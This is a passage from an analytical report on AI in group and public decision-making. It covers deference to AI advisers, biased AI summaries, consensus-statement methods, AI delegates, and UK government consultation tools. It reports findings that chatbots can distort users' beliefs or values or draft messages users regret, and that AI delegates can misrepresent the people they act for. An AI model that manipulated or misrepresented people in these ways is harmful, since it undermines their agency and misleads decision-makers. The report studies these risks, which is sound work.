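The people in these experiments decided alone. In 2023, Chiang and colleagues compared groups with individuals who used AI help to predict whether defendants would reoffend. The groups relied on the AI more, according to Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*. This result gives little support to the idea that groups resist bad advice better because one member can notice a mistake the others missed. But the comparison is now old and covers one kind of task. The newer group experiments on charities and host cities tested facilitators, so they don't show whether groups still defer more than individuals to a system that recommends an answer.

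Lee and colleagues instead gave groups an AI system that disagreed with them. They divided 48 people in South Korea into 12 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". The seniors expected a gift card worth 20,000 won and the junior one worth 15,000, and the seniors would decide afterwards whether the junior deserved another 5,000. Everyone received 20,000 in the end. Each group had two tasks, choosing an employee to promote and choosing a company to work with. The instructions steered seniors towards stability and the junior towards ambition, so that the junior would probably be in the minority. In one of the tasks, a devil's advocate based on GPT-4o argued against the emerging consensus after about every eight messages.

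With the devil's advocate, satisfaction with the process rose from 5.10 to 5.55 on a seven-point scale, and satisfaction with the decision rose from 5.31 to 5.89. Among juniors, satisfaction with the decision rose from 4.08 to 4.96. Their sense that it was safe to speak up rose from 3.67 to 4.08, but with only twelve juniors that change was not statistically significant. One junior was relieved not to be the only person with a different opinion. A senior found the system useful as a trigger at first but increasingly ignored it.

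These are all reports of how people felt. Lee and colleagues do not report whether juniors won more arguments or whether any group changed its decision. One junior doubted that the system was worth the effort if the outcome stayed the same. The experiment therefore supports the claim that artificial dissent can make a minority more comfortable with a decision, but not the claim that it protects the minority's influence.

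This kind of dissent also differs from that in Tsuchiya and Baba's panels, where an adviser disagreed because its own analysis reached a different conclusion. That disagreement therefore carried some information about the case. A devil's advocate that objects every eight messages will object to good decisions as regularly as to bad ones, which gives members some reason to stop listening.

### What people hand over to a chatbot

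Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary use rather than situations designed by researchers. For *Who's in Charge?*, they analysed 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot. The paper calls a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person has false beliefs about reality, makes value judgements that are not authentically their own, or acts against their own values.

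Their example is a public decision about clearing a forest for a development. A chatbot might convince a resident that the forest is only scrubland, or pressure her into ranking the economy above wildlife when she doesn't hold that view. Or she might know the facts and what she thinks, but be short of time and ask the chatbot to write her comment for the consultation. If the comment misstates her position, she has formally taken part while arguing for something she doesn't believe, and the official who reads it can't tell.

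Researchers can rarely tell from a transcript what a person values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They used Claude to rate this potential in each relevant conversation, from none to severe. Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Severe potential for distorted value judgements and for distorted actions was rarer, but each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those on society and culture, and fewer than 1% of those on software development.

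They also looked for signs that the harm had occurred. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief and sometimes acted on it. In 0.018%, users appeared to regret something they had done, such as sending a message that Claude drafted. These are probably underestimates, because someone who regrets a message may never return to tell the chatbot.

A separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations shows why approval is a poor warning signal. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, and to those in which they had apparently come to believe something false. Approval fell well below average only when there were signs that users had acted against their values or judgement, and those signs often included regret. Users seem to give lower ratings mainly once they have noticed the harm.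 The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether the change was in the models, the users or which conversations users chose to rate.

The figures come from private chats with one company's product, so they provide little direct evidence about committees. Claude's ratings are also rough. They were within one level of a human's in more than 95% of test cases, but the scale has only four levels, and confusing "moderate" with "severe" still counts as being within one level.

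### Justified reliance and lost agency

Sharma and colleagues treat deference as disempowering only when it leads people to false beliefs or to choices that don't fit their values. Deferring to a doctor need not be disempowering, and a driver who uses GPS loses little by being unable to navigate by the stars. (Long-term loss of skill matters more when a group may need to take a decision back from AI.)

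People are justified in relying on an adviser when they have good reason to think the advice is better than their own judgement on that question, and would probably find out if it stopped being better. A town council should probably defer to an engineer about whether a bridge can carry a 40-tonne lorry. Whether to spend the money on the bridge or the library depends on what residents want, and the engineer has no special authority on that. The council loses agency if it would have approved whatever the adviser recommended, or if advice that seems purely technical also decides what the council's aims should be.

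Override rates alone cannot distinguish justified reliance from lost agency. When cases have a correct answer, Tsuchiya and Baba's pair of measures works much better. An organisation could slip some cases with known answers into its ordinary work, attach deliberately wrong advice to a few of them, and count how often people followed the good advice and how often they rejected the bad.

Most collective decisions have no known correct answer, so researchers could instead test deference by varying the recommendation. For example, forty similar committees could choose between opening a library on Sundays and opening it on weekday evenings. An AI system would recommend Sundays to twenty of them and evenings to the other twenty, giving the strongest honest argument for its recommendation. If eighteen committees in each group followed the recommendation, the advice would be determining the choice.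 The choice would reflect the members' own priorities if about fourteen in each group chose Sundays.

An intermediate result would be harder to interpret, because good arguments ought to change some minds. The researchers could then show every committee the case for the other option and let it vote again. If many committees reversed their decision, the original recommendation probably succeeded largely because members had heard only one side. Asking members privately for their views before the advice, right after it and a few weeks later would help to distinguish conviction from pressure and from a temporary effect.

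A group can end up worse off when its members rely on AI advice, even if each member is justified in doing so. Before they saw any advice, the participants in the panel study were right 64% of the time on average, while each AI adviser was right 70% of the time. An average participant would therefore have gained by copying an adviser, although some of the best would not. But if five people are each right 64% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority is right about 75% of the time. If all five copy the same adviser, the group is right only 70% of the time. Real members' mistakes overlap, which would shrink the difference and might remove it. Scoring the members one at a time would show their improvement from 64% to 70% but not the group's loss.

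## Tests of AI summaries and AI delegates

An AI summary is easier to check than an AI adviser's influence on a committee. The comments or speeches behind the summary usually still exist, but nobody can see what the committee would have decided without the adviser. Researchers can also check an AI delegate by asking the person it acts for whether it represented them accurately.

### What 18 models left out

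*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) audits AI summaries. The researchers collected 3,000 written opinions from people in the United States, 300 on each of ten questions, such as how to change tipping and whether to accept more refugees. Eighteen language models then summarised the opinions in batches of 10 to 300.

To find out what people think of such summaries, the researchers recruited another 4,500 participants. Each wrote an opinion on one question, read an AI summary of what others had written, and rated from 1 to 5 how well it reflected their perspective. They also rated how informative and balanced it was, and how much they would approve of policymakers using it. The researchers trained a small language model, DeliberationJudge, to predict these ratings. It then scored each new summary against every opinion in its batch from 0 to 1, where 0.125 equals one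 step on the five-point scale.

The best model averaged 0.62 across the four ratings and the worst averaged 0.55. Scores improved as batches grew to about 100 opinions, then levelled off.

The researchers looked for minority views in two ways. They collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions, about US tariffs and about how AI had changed people's lives, and asked people whether their view differed from that of most Americans. Every model's summaries represented those who said yes less well than the others. The gap was as large as 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. The researchers also used software to pick out opinions with an unusual meaning. Across all ten questions, these scored 0.036 lower than the rest on average, about 34 times the gap for opinions picked at random. For the unusual opinions, the gap ranged from 0.031 to 0.040 across models.

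The loss was therefore consistent but fairly small. A gap of 0.036 is less than a third of a step on the five-point scale, and even 0.08 is about two-thirds of a step. But an average can hide a few people whose views were lost completely.

On tariffs, "minority" opinions were those the software found unusual among supporters, opponents or the undecided, with each group searched separately. The result therefore shows that unusual reasons are underrepresented, but not that the smaller side is. One of the unusual opinions on AI came from someone who used it to help ferment kombucha. A summary of 1,000 comments can reasonably leave that out, but omitting an unusual comment would be serious if it warned of a flood risk. The people who felt outnumbered were mostly a different group, with less than 10% overlap with the software's selection. Many of them held fairly common views but expressed them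 with uncertainty.

DeliberationJudge is another reason for caution, because its scores correlated only moderately with human ratings (about 0.48, compared with 0.20 for the next best model). If it tends to give unusual opinions lower scores regardless of what the summary contains, some of the gap comes from the judge. The comparison with random opinions doesn't rule this out.

The evidence that input order affects AI summaries is weaker than some descriptions suggest. The audit's researchers tested whether an opinion's place in a list of 500 or 1,000 affected how well the summary represented it, and they found no consistent pattern. They tested only two models, GPT-5-mini and a version of Qwen3. Even so, the audit's introduction lists order bias among its findings, and Enríquez and colleagues say that AI summaries vary with the order of the inputs.

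### Speakers in the middle of a debate

Order mattered much more in summaries of European Parliament debates. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025) tested five models on 1,242 speeches from 50 debates held in 2005 and 2006. It checked whether each speaker's views appeared in the summary under the right name, which standard measures of summary quality barely reflect.

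Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with a debate about office spending. John wants to spend more on doughnuts, Paul calls that a waste of money, and Ringo wants pastries. A standard measure compares the summary with the whole debate. The researchers instead compare what the summary attributes to each speaker with what that speaker said.

| Summary of the doughnut debate | Whole-debate score | Speaker-by-speaker score |
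|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| John's and Paul's positions swapped | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Ringo left out | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Fair paraphrase | 0.62 | 0.56 |

The whole-debate measure ranks the fair paraphrase last, below a summary that reverses two people's positions. The speaker-by-speaker measure ranks the paraphrase above both bad summaries, but only by about 0.05, so it still penalises rewording heavily.

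In the real test, a separate model read only the summary and wrote down what the summary attributed to a particular speaker. The researchers compared this reconstruction with the original speech. Recall measures how much of the speech appears in the reconstruction, so low recall indicates omission. Precision measures how much of the reconstruction the speech supports, so low precision indicates misattribution. Three human annotators checked reconstructions for 30 speakers and judged 96% of the reconstructions accurate.

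The summaries generally represented speakers in the middle of a debate worst. The estimates imply that when Claude Sonnet 4 summarised a debate in one step, the first speaker scored about 0.46 on a combination of recall and precision, and a speaker halfway through scored about 0.17. GPT-5 had a much smaller gap, from about 0.50 to 0.42. Phi-4 and Gemma 3, two small models, left out many of the middle speakers.

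The simplest remedy, telling the model to give all speakers equal attention, had no significant effect on the order bias, and GPT-5 represented speakers less accurately overall when it received this instruction. It helped more to have the model work in stages. The model first summarised each speech separately under fixed headings for the issue, position, argument and proposal, then merged the summaries under each heading, and finally combined the results. With this method, Claude Sonnet 4's implied score was about 0.38 for the first speaker and 0.26 for one in the middle. The gap narrowed partly because middle speakers' scores rose and partly because early speakers' scores fell.

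Speakers of languages with less text online still fared worse, even when the model worked from the Parliament's official English translations. Those translations often passed through a third language, which may have lost some of the meaning, and the scoring tools are also less reliable for such languages. The Claude models included more of what left-of-centre parties had said. Phi-4 showed the same lean only after the staged method had brought middle speakers back into its summaries, because it had previously left out too many people from every party for the difference to show. The party gap came mainly from omission, so a reader could check every statement in the summary against the transcript, find no errors, and still get a lopsided picture.

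The two studies' results on order may differ because they measure different things. If comment 12 and comment 500 both ask for a later bus, and the model effectively reads only comment 12, DeliberationJudge would count both people as represented because the summary mentions a later bus. Cunningham and colleagues' measure would record an omission because the second person's name is missing. The more lenient standard is often good enough for a consultation, but it doesn't protect someone whose point nobody else made. The choice of models may also explain part of the difference. Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

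### The model as author of a compromise

A consensus statement is harder to audit than a summary because it is supposed to contain something new. Letting people write freely, instead of choosing from an organiser's list, reduces the organiser's power to set the agenda. Blair and Larson (2026), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, accept this but argue that the model can acquire a new form of agenda control. A model asked for a fair statement has to interpret "fair", make trade-offs and select which parts of people's opinions to emphasise, and nobody can inspect how it did so. A later vote among the drafts, as in the Habermas Machine, does not remove this control.

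Their alternative builds the statement piece by piece. For each participant, a language model estimates how well each possible next phrase fits that person's opinion. Multiplying these estimates gives the participant's score for the whole statement. The method then chooses the statement with the highest minimum score, so that the worst-off participant does as well as possible.

In Blair and Larson's example, two people discuss the future of energy. One writes "Go solar" and the other "Go nuclear". Every candidate statement begins with "We should".

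| Rest of the statement | Solar supporter | Nuclear supporter | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| invest in clean energy with a diverse portfolio | 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 | 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 | 0.56 |
| go nuclear | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| invest in clean energy, prioritising solar | 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 | 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 | 0.14 |
| wait and see | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The diverse portfolio statement wins because the lower of its two scores, 0.56, is higher than the lower score of any other statement. Almost any sensible rule would also pick it, because both participants give it their highest score.

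If nobody in the example proposes the words "with a diverse portfolio", "Go nuclear" wins with a lower score of 0.20, against 0.14 for prioritising solar. The solar supporter would lose because that phrase was missing, and a difference of 0.06 between two estimates would decide the group's energy policy.

In Blair and Larson's method, a base language model suggests likely next words, and one version of their search considers only two at each step. People can inspect the scores and the selection rule, which is an improvement, but some agenda control remains with the base model. The choice of candidates also matters for groups that would accept a lottery over several statements. Blair and Larson show how to choose the odds so that no subgroup could do better for its members with its proportional share of the probability, but this guarantee covers only the statements under consideration. They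 prove that shortening the list to save computing time can make the result worse by any factor if it removes statements that everyone values.

Blair and Larson tested single statements on three issues from the Habermas Machine's data. They scored each statement by how unlikely the text looked from the viewpoint of the least satisfied participant, so lower scores were better. Their best search averaged 2.9, compared with 9.7 for a version of the Habermas Machine that used the same underlying model and 15.7 for the original. But the search was designed to minimize this score, and the participants in those discussions did not rate the new statements. In a separate check on 42 people's ratings of statements about abortion, the model's estimates matched the ratings only loosely, though they matched better when the model was given more of each person's writing. Blair and Larson advise groups to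 treat the output as material for discussion, not as a binding decision.

### How Habermolt and pluralistic agents work

Blair and Larson use a model of each participant only to score text, whereas a delegate acts for the participant.

*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys et al., 2026) describes a public website where AI agents deliberate for their users. Each agent interviews its user and keeps what it learns in a written profile. It looks through the open discussions at intervals the user chooses and joins those for which it judges the profile sufficient. It writes a short opinion in the user's name, may propose a group statement, and ranks all the proposed statements. The Schulze method, which the Habermas Machine also used, picks the winner. Users can edit or withdraw anything their agent has written, and the site then recalculates the result. A weekly email shows each user one of their agent's recent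 actions to review. At the time of the report, 159 agents had produced 2,404 opinions in 140 discussions.

In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, each "pluralistic agent" interviews one person and then speaks for them in a group discussion, sending one message per round. Another AI system, the Policy Writer, redrafts the group's policy as the discussion goes on.

The researchers first tried this on 1,000 open-ended discussions with simulated people. Every discussion ended at the earliest possible round because the agents already agreed. Agents for people with different interests should probably disagree about something, so this agreement may not have reflected real common ground. The researchers therefore switched to having the agents divide a budget among four priorities, so that more for one meant less for another.

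Budgets also made it possible to measure a person's influence by how similar the final budget was to the one they wanted. Suppose someone wants a split of 40/30/20/10 and the group settles on 25/25/25/25. The four differences add up to 40 points, half of that is 20, and the similarity is 100 minus 20, or 80. In 5,947 simulated discussions, the final budget was closer to what a person wanted if they told their agent to write longer messages, cooperate less or state their preferences in numbers. Agents that spoke later also had more influence, as did those running on Claude Opus 5. Two people with equally accurate agents could therefore have unequal influence because one of them wrote better instructions or had a better model.

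### How closely delegates match people

Low and colleagues had no direct measure of accuracy, so they measured how similar the agents' opinions were to one another. On a scale where 1 means the same meaning, opinions that agents wrote on their own had an average similarity of 0.745 within a discussion, compared with 0.649 for opinions written after an interview on the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase, "Technical safety governance is". Longer profiles did not make opinions more distinctive, and opinions from agents that users ran on their own software were just as similar, at 0.747.

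This suggests that a language model often substitutes its usual answer for the user's. The evidence is indirect, since people who agree should have similar opinions, and only 33 opinions came from topic interviews. Still, if the agents were using what made their users different, a longer profile should have helped.

Of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted on the site, only 8 had ever revised one. The rest may have been satisfied or may never have looked. Users who did object often wanted to soften a claim. One, for example, changed AI from "essential" to "supporting" infrastructure. The site instructs agents to state a clear position and forbids hedges such as "however", which may partly explain these objections. Correcting the profile also affects only future opinions, so anything the agent has already said elsewhere stays as it is unless the user finds it.

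The winning statements on Habermolt tended to be vague. Two AI judges gave them 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for being specific enough to act on. When the researchers told a single model to write concrete statements from the same opinions, those statements scored 3.9 and 2.9. Low and colleagues see a trade-off between being concrete and being representative, but the judges differed on whether the concrete statements were less representative. One picked them over a baseline statement in 26% of its clear verdicts, and the other in 87%. It would have been a better test to ask the users how well the statements represented them.

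The trial of pluralistic agents involved 746 people in three separate exercises. Participants joined a discussion themselves, had an agent take part for them, or gave their views to a single AI system that wrote the budget alone. All the other members of the discussion groups were AI agents. On a ten-point scale, participants rated direct discussion 7.6, the agents 6.9 and the single system 6.1. The researchers report that agents closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single system and direct discussion. That figure matches the results of one questionnaire, but on the ten-point scale the agents closed only a little over half the gap.

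Participants generally agreed that their agent had represented their opinions accurately and had said nothing they would not have said. But one felt the agent had been "steamrolled", and another reported having "no agency in the discussion". People can recognise their own views in a transcript without knowing whether they would have made the same concessions.

Other researchers have used stricter tests. Low and colleagues cite Jarrett and colleagues (2025), who define a faithful delegate as one that leads the group to the same outcome as the person would have. The pluralistic agents paper cites a 2024 study by Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo, in which AI delegates predicted individual policy choices better than people's political orientation did. This result is encouraging, but delegates can beat that baseline and still make many mistakes.

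### What errors do to a close vote

Suppose 1,001 people let delegates vote for them on a proposal that 511 support and 490 oppose. The error rates here are assumptions, because neither Habermolt nor the pluralistic agents trial measured how often a delegate would vote against the view of the person it represents.

If each delegate has a 10% chance of error, independent of the others, the expected number of votes in favour is 511 × 0.9 + 490 × 0.1, or about 509. The average margin falls from 21 votes to about 17. The number of votes in favour has a standard deviation of about 9.5, and the proposal fails, with 500 votes or fewer, about 19% of the time. With an error rate of 5%, the wrong side wins about 9% of the time, and with 20%, it wins about 31% of the time.

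Independent errors matter less in a large electorate. With a million voters split 51 to 49, a 10% error rate would almost never change the result, because mistakes in one direction nearly cancel those in the other.

Errors that favor one side don't cancel out. Among the 1,001 people, the proposal fails if 11 supporters' delegates vote against it and all the others vote correctly, an error rate of about 1%. In the electorate of a million, suppose delegates cast the wrong vote for 12% of supporters and 10% of opponents. The proposal then receives 0.51 × 0.88 + 0.49 × 0.10, or 49.8% of the vote, and loses, even though 89% of the delegates vote correctly.

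Habermolt's opinions were similar even across different software, which is a reason to expect delegates' errors to lean one way. The party gap in the parliamentary summaries is another reason, although writing a summary is a different task from casting a vote. To judge whether delegates are safe for close votes, organisers would therefore need the error rate for each side as well as the overall accuracy.

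### Speaking for people who are absent

The case for delegates is stronger when turnout would otherwise be low. Suppose that without delegates, only 179 of the 511 supporters and 220 of the 490 opponents would vote, perhaps because more supporters work evenings. The proposal would fail by 41 votes. If everyone had a delegate with an independent 10% chance of voting wrongly, the proposal would pass about four times out of five, as the majority wanted.

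Low and colleagues make this argument for people who lack the time or access to take part directly. An agent can closely follow 140 discussions, which no person could do. The pluralistic agents paper adds that delegates could work on technical questions that would otherwise require training, or on policies that depend on information a company or government cannot release. Some of its participants also found it hard to keep up with AI agents in a live discussion and might have welcomed a representative.

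The objection is that correctly predicting someone's view doesn't mean they participated. Suppose officials at a town hall correctly predict how a night-shift nurse would vote and count that vote without telling her. The result is the same as if she had voted, but she made no choice, she can't explain or withdraw the vote, and nobody had the chance to change her mind.

This objection holds even if delegates are perfectly accurate. With perfect delegates, the outcome would change whenever enough people's views changed, so the group would pass the test of whether different input changes the result. But the nurse would still have no part in making the decision. People who value participation only because it brings outcomes into line with what people want should have little objection to the town hall, but accuracy doesn't answer the objection for people who also value making the choice.

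Authorisation answers part of the objection. If the nurse appoints a delegate, tells it what she thinks and can overrule it before the count, she has done something much like appointing a human proxy. Habermolt's users write their own profiles and can correct their agents, but they need not know about most of the discussions their agents join. They have given general permission, which is very different from making a decision about a particular question.

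A harder problem is that discussion is supposed to change people's minds. Low and colleagues acknowledge that on Habermolt the human is absent from the stage where most of the activity happens. In the trial of pluralistic agents, participants' preferred budgets shifted by an average of 15.4 percentage points over a direct discussion and 13.9 points when an agent took part for them. Some of that shift may come from people answering inconsistently. But a delegate that reproduced someone's initial budget exactly could still be about 15 points away from what the same person wanted after discussing it.

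Defenders can fairly reply that most of these people would otherwise have no discussion and no vote. Elected representatives also decide many things their voters never hear about. But voters can question and remove those representatives, while a delegate that nobody checks faces no such pressure. The pluralistic agents researchers themselves recommend using delegates to amplify people's input, not replace it.

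Participation figures will become harder to interpret if delegates spread. Low and colleagues warn that agents which misrepresent their users could distort decisions while giving the appearance of broad participation. In their comparison of Habermolt opinions, 766 came from hosted agents acting on their own and 33 followed an interview in which the user had discussed the topic. Reporting only the total would hide the fact that agents produced most of these opinions on their own.

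## AI in public consultations, assemblies and government posts

Governments already use AI to sort public comments on welfare benefits, water companies and cosmetic treatments. The UK has published unusually detailed records of this, mostly about Consult, a tool that groups written answers to public consultations by theme. The government team that built Consult also wrote its evaluations, which is a reason for caution about their conclusions, but the team published enough detail for outsiders to check some of them.

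### How officials read responses before AI

According to *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025), the UK government runs about 600 consultations a year, some of which receive more than 100,000 responses. Officials had no standard way of analysing the responses, according to the public record of Consult kept by DSIT, the UK's science and technology department. Civil servants read the responses, sorted them by theme and counted them by hand, often over many months, or a contractor did it for them.

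Analysts usually drew up a list of themes from a sample of responses, then sorted the other responses into those themes. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025), which covers a separate tool, says the department's guidance recommends a sample of 100 to 200. It adds that analysts sometimes study only a sample in larger consultations.

A random sample of 200 responses would include a view held by one respondent in a hundred about 87% of the time, but a view held by one in a thousand only 18% of the time. In a consultation with 50,000 responses, 50 people would hold the rarer view. An attentive analyst could still add a theme for that view later, but only after reading one of those 50 responses.

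In an early test that DSIT describes, officials also made procedural errors on 29 of 1,200 responses, sometimes missing all or part of a response. Two officials who labelled the same answers chose identical themes 62% of the time. AI therefore has to be compared with hurried and inconsistent human reading, because officials have rarely read every response patiently.

### How Consult sorts answers

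The version of Consult that DSIT recorded in May 2025 ran on GPT-4o. It first added background to the consultation question and classified each answer as for or against the proposal. It then extracted themes from batches of answers, merged similar ones and reworded them in neutral language. Finally, it assigned each answer to one theme, several or none. Officials could edit the list of themes before the last step and correct the assignments after it.

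The merging step gives the tool some control over the agenda, because anyone who later looks at the totals sees only the themes that remain after merging. In the first live use of Consult, the final lists had 10 to 18 themes per question.

### The Scottish pilot

That first live use was in a Scottish consultation on regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures, such as Botox injections, which drew 2,207 responses between December 2024 and February 2025. People kept a good deal of control over the analysis. According to the Scottish Government's *Regulation and licensing of non-surgical cosmetic procedures*, officials could add, split, combine and reword themes, and a team member read every response to check how Consult had sorted it.

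Makinson and colleagues report that reviewers left Consult's themes unchanged for 60% of responses. The tool's F1 score was 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1, where missing a theme or adding a wrong one lowers the score. Reviewers added a theme 1,671 times and removed one 763 times. Half of the checks took 23 seconds or less.

These corrections changed which theme came first in the question that Makinson and colleagues use as an illustration, although the researchers call the effect on the ranking of themes negligible. Consult counted 318 mentions of theme A and 277 of theme B, while the reviewers counted 250 and 329. A minister would see the same top three themes for that question in either count, but a different most-mentioned theme. On two other questions, a theme moved five places.

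Answers that fitted no theme were a bigger problem. Consult used the label "Other" 47 times and the reviewers used it 793 times. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added "Other", they also removed "No Reason Given", so they saw a reason where Consult had recorded none. Not all of the 793 labels mark lost views, because some reviewers used "Other" for negative comments that had no obvious place among the neutral themes, and some had overlooked an existing theme.

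When the officials went back to these answers, they found that Consult's original long list had covered most of the missing themes. These were lost either when Consult condensed the list or when officials edited it. The officials concluded that they should have trusted the AI's themes more and changed them less. Human review may not always protect unusual views, because reviewers can also remove them when tidying a list.

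It is hard to say what the responses changed. nen.press' *Improving the safety of non-surgical cosmetic procedures* reported that the government afterwards proposed a minimum age of 18 for all procedures and different rules for three groups of treatments. But a UK government press release shows that a bill had already been announced on 6 May, before the consultation response came out. Scottish officials had also met many of the people affected, including 71 practitioners who were not healthcare professionals, at two events. These practitioners stood to lose most and had been heard less while the proposals were written, so the meetings may have mattered more than any count of themes.

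### From a benefits consultation to a decision

In spring 2025 the UK government consulted on changes to disability benefits and employment support. Its 17 open questions drew far more answers than the Scottish ones, and Consult helped analyse those answers. Suppose a carer answers question 8, about who should have to do what in return for benefits. She writes that all requirements should stop for a month whenever the person she cares for leaves hospital. Her point could be lost at several stages.

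| Stage | How the carer's point could disappear | Would the decision-maker know? |
|---|---|---|
| The department writes the questions | No question invites it | Yes, if anyone thinks to ask |
| Consult and officials agree the themes | They merge it into "Tailored Requirements and Support" | Only by checking the long list |
| Consult sorts the answers | It gets the wrong theme or none | Only if someone reads the answer |
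| The department publishes the results | It falls into "Other" | They would see the size of "Other" but not its contents |
| Ministers decide | They reject it | Yes |

The first stage caused the most controversy. The government planned to tighten the rules for Personal Independence Payment (PIP), which helps disabled people with extra costs, but it did not consult on whether to do so. Question 2 asked only what support to offer people who would lose the payment. Northern Ireland's human rights commission objected that making major changes without consultation was not effective participation (NIHRC, 2025). Leaving that decision out of the consultation is also hard to reconcile with the Gunning principle that people should be consulted while proposals are at a formative stage.

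Many people answered the missing question anyway. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Government Response to the Pathways to Work Consultation* (2025) lists "Maintain Current PIP Criteria" as the most common theme under question 2, with 5,917 mentions, and says more than half of responses raised it. (The published figures are slightly inconsistent. The department gives 12,526 answers to that question, which would make the share 47%, but its percentages imply a total of about 11,500.) Tick-boxes about support would have hidden this objection to the question's premise, but open answers let people raise it and the analysis showed how common it was.

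The route people used to respond also affected where their views appeared. Of 47,983 responses, 33,220 answered questions the department had not asked, and nearly all of those came through one campaigning platform with its own surveys. The department says it analysed these responses consistently, but its tables of leading themes for each question cover the direct responses.

For the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), 125 people checked samples of the answers at the sorting stage. Reviewers marked 4.5% of answers "None of the above", an option Consult did not have, meaning that the answer made a real point that no theme covered. The rate was almost identical for people who reported a disability and people who did not, which is reassuring about one kind of bias. But if the same rate applied to all 8,090 answers to question 1, about 364 people would have made a point that no theme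 covered. Reviewers also checked at most 6,200 of the 12,526 answers to question 2, so a mistake in one of the others could easily have gone unnoticed at that stage.

The published table for each question lists ten themes and an "Other" row, which combines less common themes with answers that made no substantive point. "Other" accounts for 18% of answers to question 9 and 47% of answers to question 8 (3,135 people). The table doesn't show how many of those 3,135 people made a substantive point. Officials can look up the original answers in Consult, so they could still find the carer's point if they looked for it.

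The government dropped the PIP change while the consultation was still open, so the final analysis cannot have been the cause. Officials may have seen early results, because Consult began generating themes before the closing date, but a rebellion among the government's own MPs is a much more likely explanation. On everything else, the department said in October 2025 that it was considering the responses along with the views of five committees of disabled people and other experts. This doesn't show that any response changed a policy.

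### What the agreement scores measure

Incubator for AI reports that Consult's themes matched reviewers' themes more closely than reviewers' themes matched each other. A single reviewer kept Consult's themes for 73% of answers (F1 score 0.816), while two reviewers who checked the same answer ended up with identical themes 65% of the time (F1 score 0.710).

The comparison favours Consult, because the reviewers saw its themes first and then decided whether to change them. Suppose each reviewer independently leaves Consult's answer unchanged, and so agrees with it, 80% of the time. Two reviewers will then both leave it unchanged only 64% of the time, and when one or both of them edit it, they will often end up with different themes. Consult would therefore appear more reliable than people even if its answers were mediocre and the reviewers were just reluctant to edit. The comparison doesn't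 establish whether its answers were mediocre.

The results for the campaign responses are another reason for caution. In the first round of checks, Consult's F1 scores against the reviewers were about 0.46 and 0.42, and the reviewers scored about 0.48 against each other. In the second round, Consult scored about 0.86. The tool itself is unlikely to have improved that much between rounds, so the score probably depends heavily on the list of themes or on how the reviewers approached the task.

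The transport department avoided part of this problem when it tested CAT, a tool it developed with the Alan Turing Institute. In "blind" tests, the department compared CAT's output with analyses by people who had not seen that output. CAT had analysed 200,000 responses by the time of the evaluation.

| CAT's results | Blind tests | Live use, where people reviewed CAT's output |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the human-approved themes that CAT found | About 75% | 90% |
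| F1 score for sorting answers into themes | 0.75 | 0.93 |

We would expect this gap if people tend to accept what they see on the screen, but it doesn't measure that effect precisely because the two kinds of test used different questions. The blind figures are the better guide to how CAT performs without help, and they imply that it misses about a quarter of the themes that human analysts would have listed.

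A second human team might also miss a quarter of the first team's themes, but the Department for Transport found no study that compared the themes separate human teams identified in the same responses.

Rare views remain the least tested. When the Incubator for AI checked whether reviewers' corrections changed the ranking of themes, it left out every theme that appeared in fewer than 5% of the answers to a question. This makes sense for judging the main findings, but it would exclude the carer's point about hospital stays. CAT searches separately for rare themes, which the transport department calls "golden insights". The department also has people read a random sample of responses to make sure that no main theme is missing, and it makes checking how individual answers were sorted optional. This is probably a sensible use of the readers' time, since the Scottish reviewers found the list of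 themes to be the weak point.

### Fifty thousand responses about water

The Independent Water Commission (2025), which reviewed the regulation of water companies in England and Wales, received 50,114 responses. About 96% of them came through four campaigns. The AI tool Consult helped identify themes in the open answers to the commission's questionnaire. Policy experts individually read the long submissions that water companies, regulators and campaign groups sent in other formats.

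A water company was therefore likely to have an expert read its whole argument, while a resident's comment was more likely just to be counted. Long submissions contain technical evidence, which is a good reason to treat them differently, and officials without AI would probably have made a similar distinction. But it gave the two groups different chances of shaping the commission's reasoning, which the figure of 50,114 does not show. The questionnaire's closed options had limits too. When the commission asked people which outcome they cared about most, 17% chose "Other". Among the 361 who explained their answer, the most common theme was nationalisation.

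Some of the government's claims about this exercise are easier to check than others. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* gives F1 scores of 0.79 and 0.82 for Consult, compared with 0.74 between human reviewers. MLex's *UK govt AI tool accelerated decision to abolish water regulator* (2025) summarises a later release that put the cost of the sorting at £240 and the time experts took to check it at 22 hours. If 22 hours is the total for everyone involved, the experts had less than 1.6 seconds per response, so they must have checked a sample. At 19 seconds each, the median in the benefits evaluation, they could have checked about 4,200 answers.

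According to the same release, Consult sped up the decision to abolish Ofwat, the water regulator. Verifying this claim would require a credible estimate of how long the decision would have taken without the tool. Even if the claim is true, it does not show that the responses influenced the decision, because counting them faster can bring forward a decision that ministers would have made regardless of the responses.

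### Polis and Albania's AI minister

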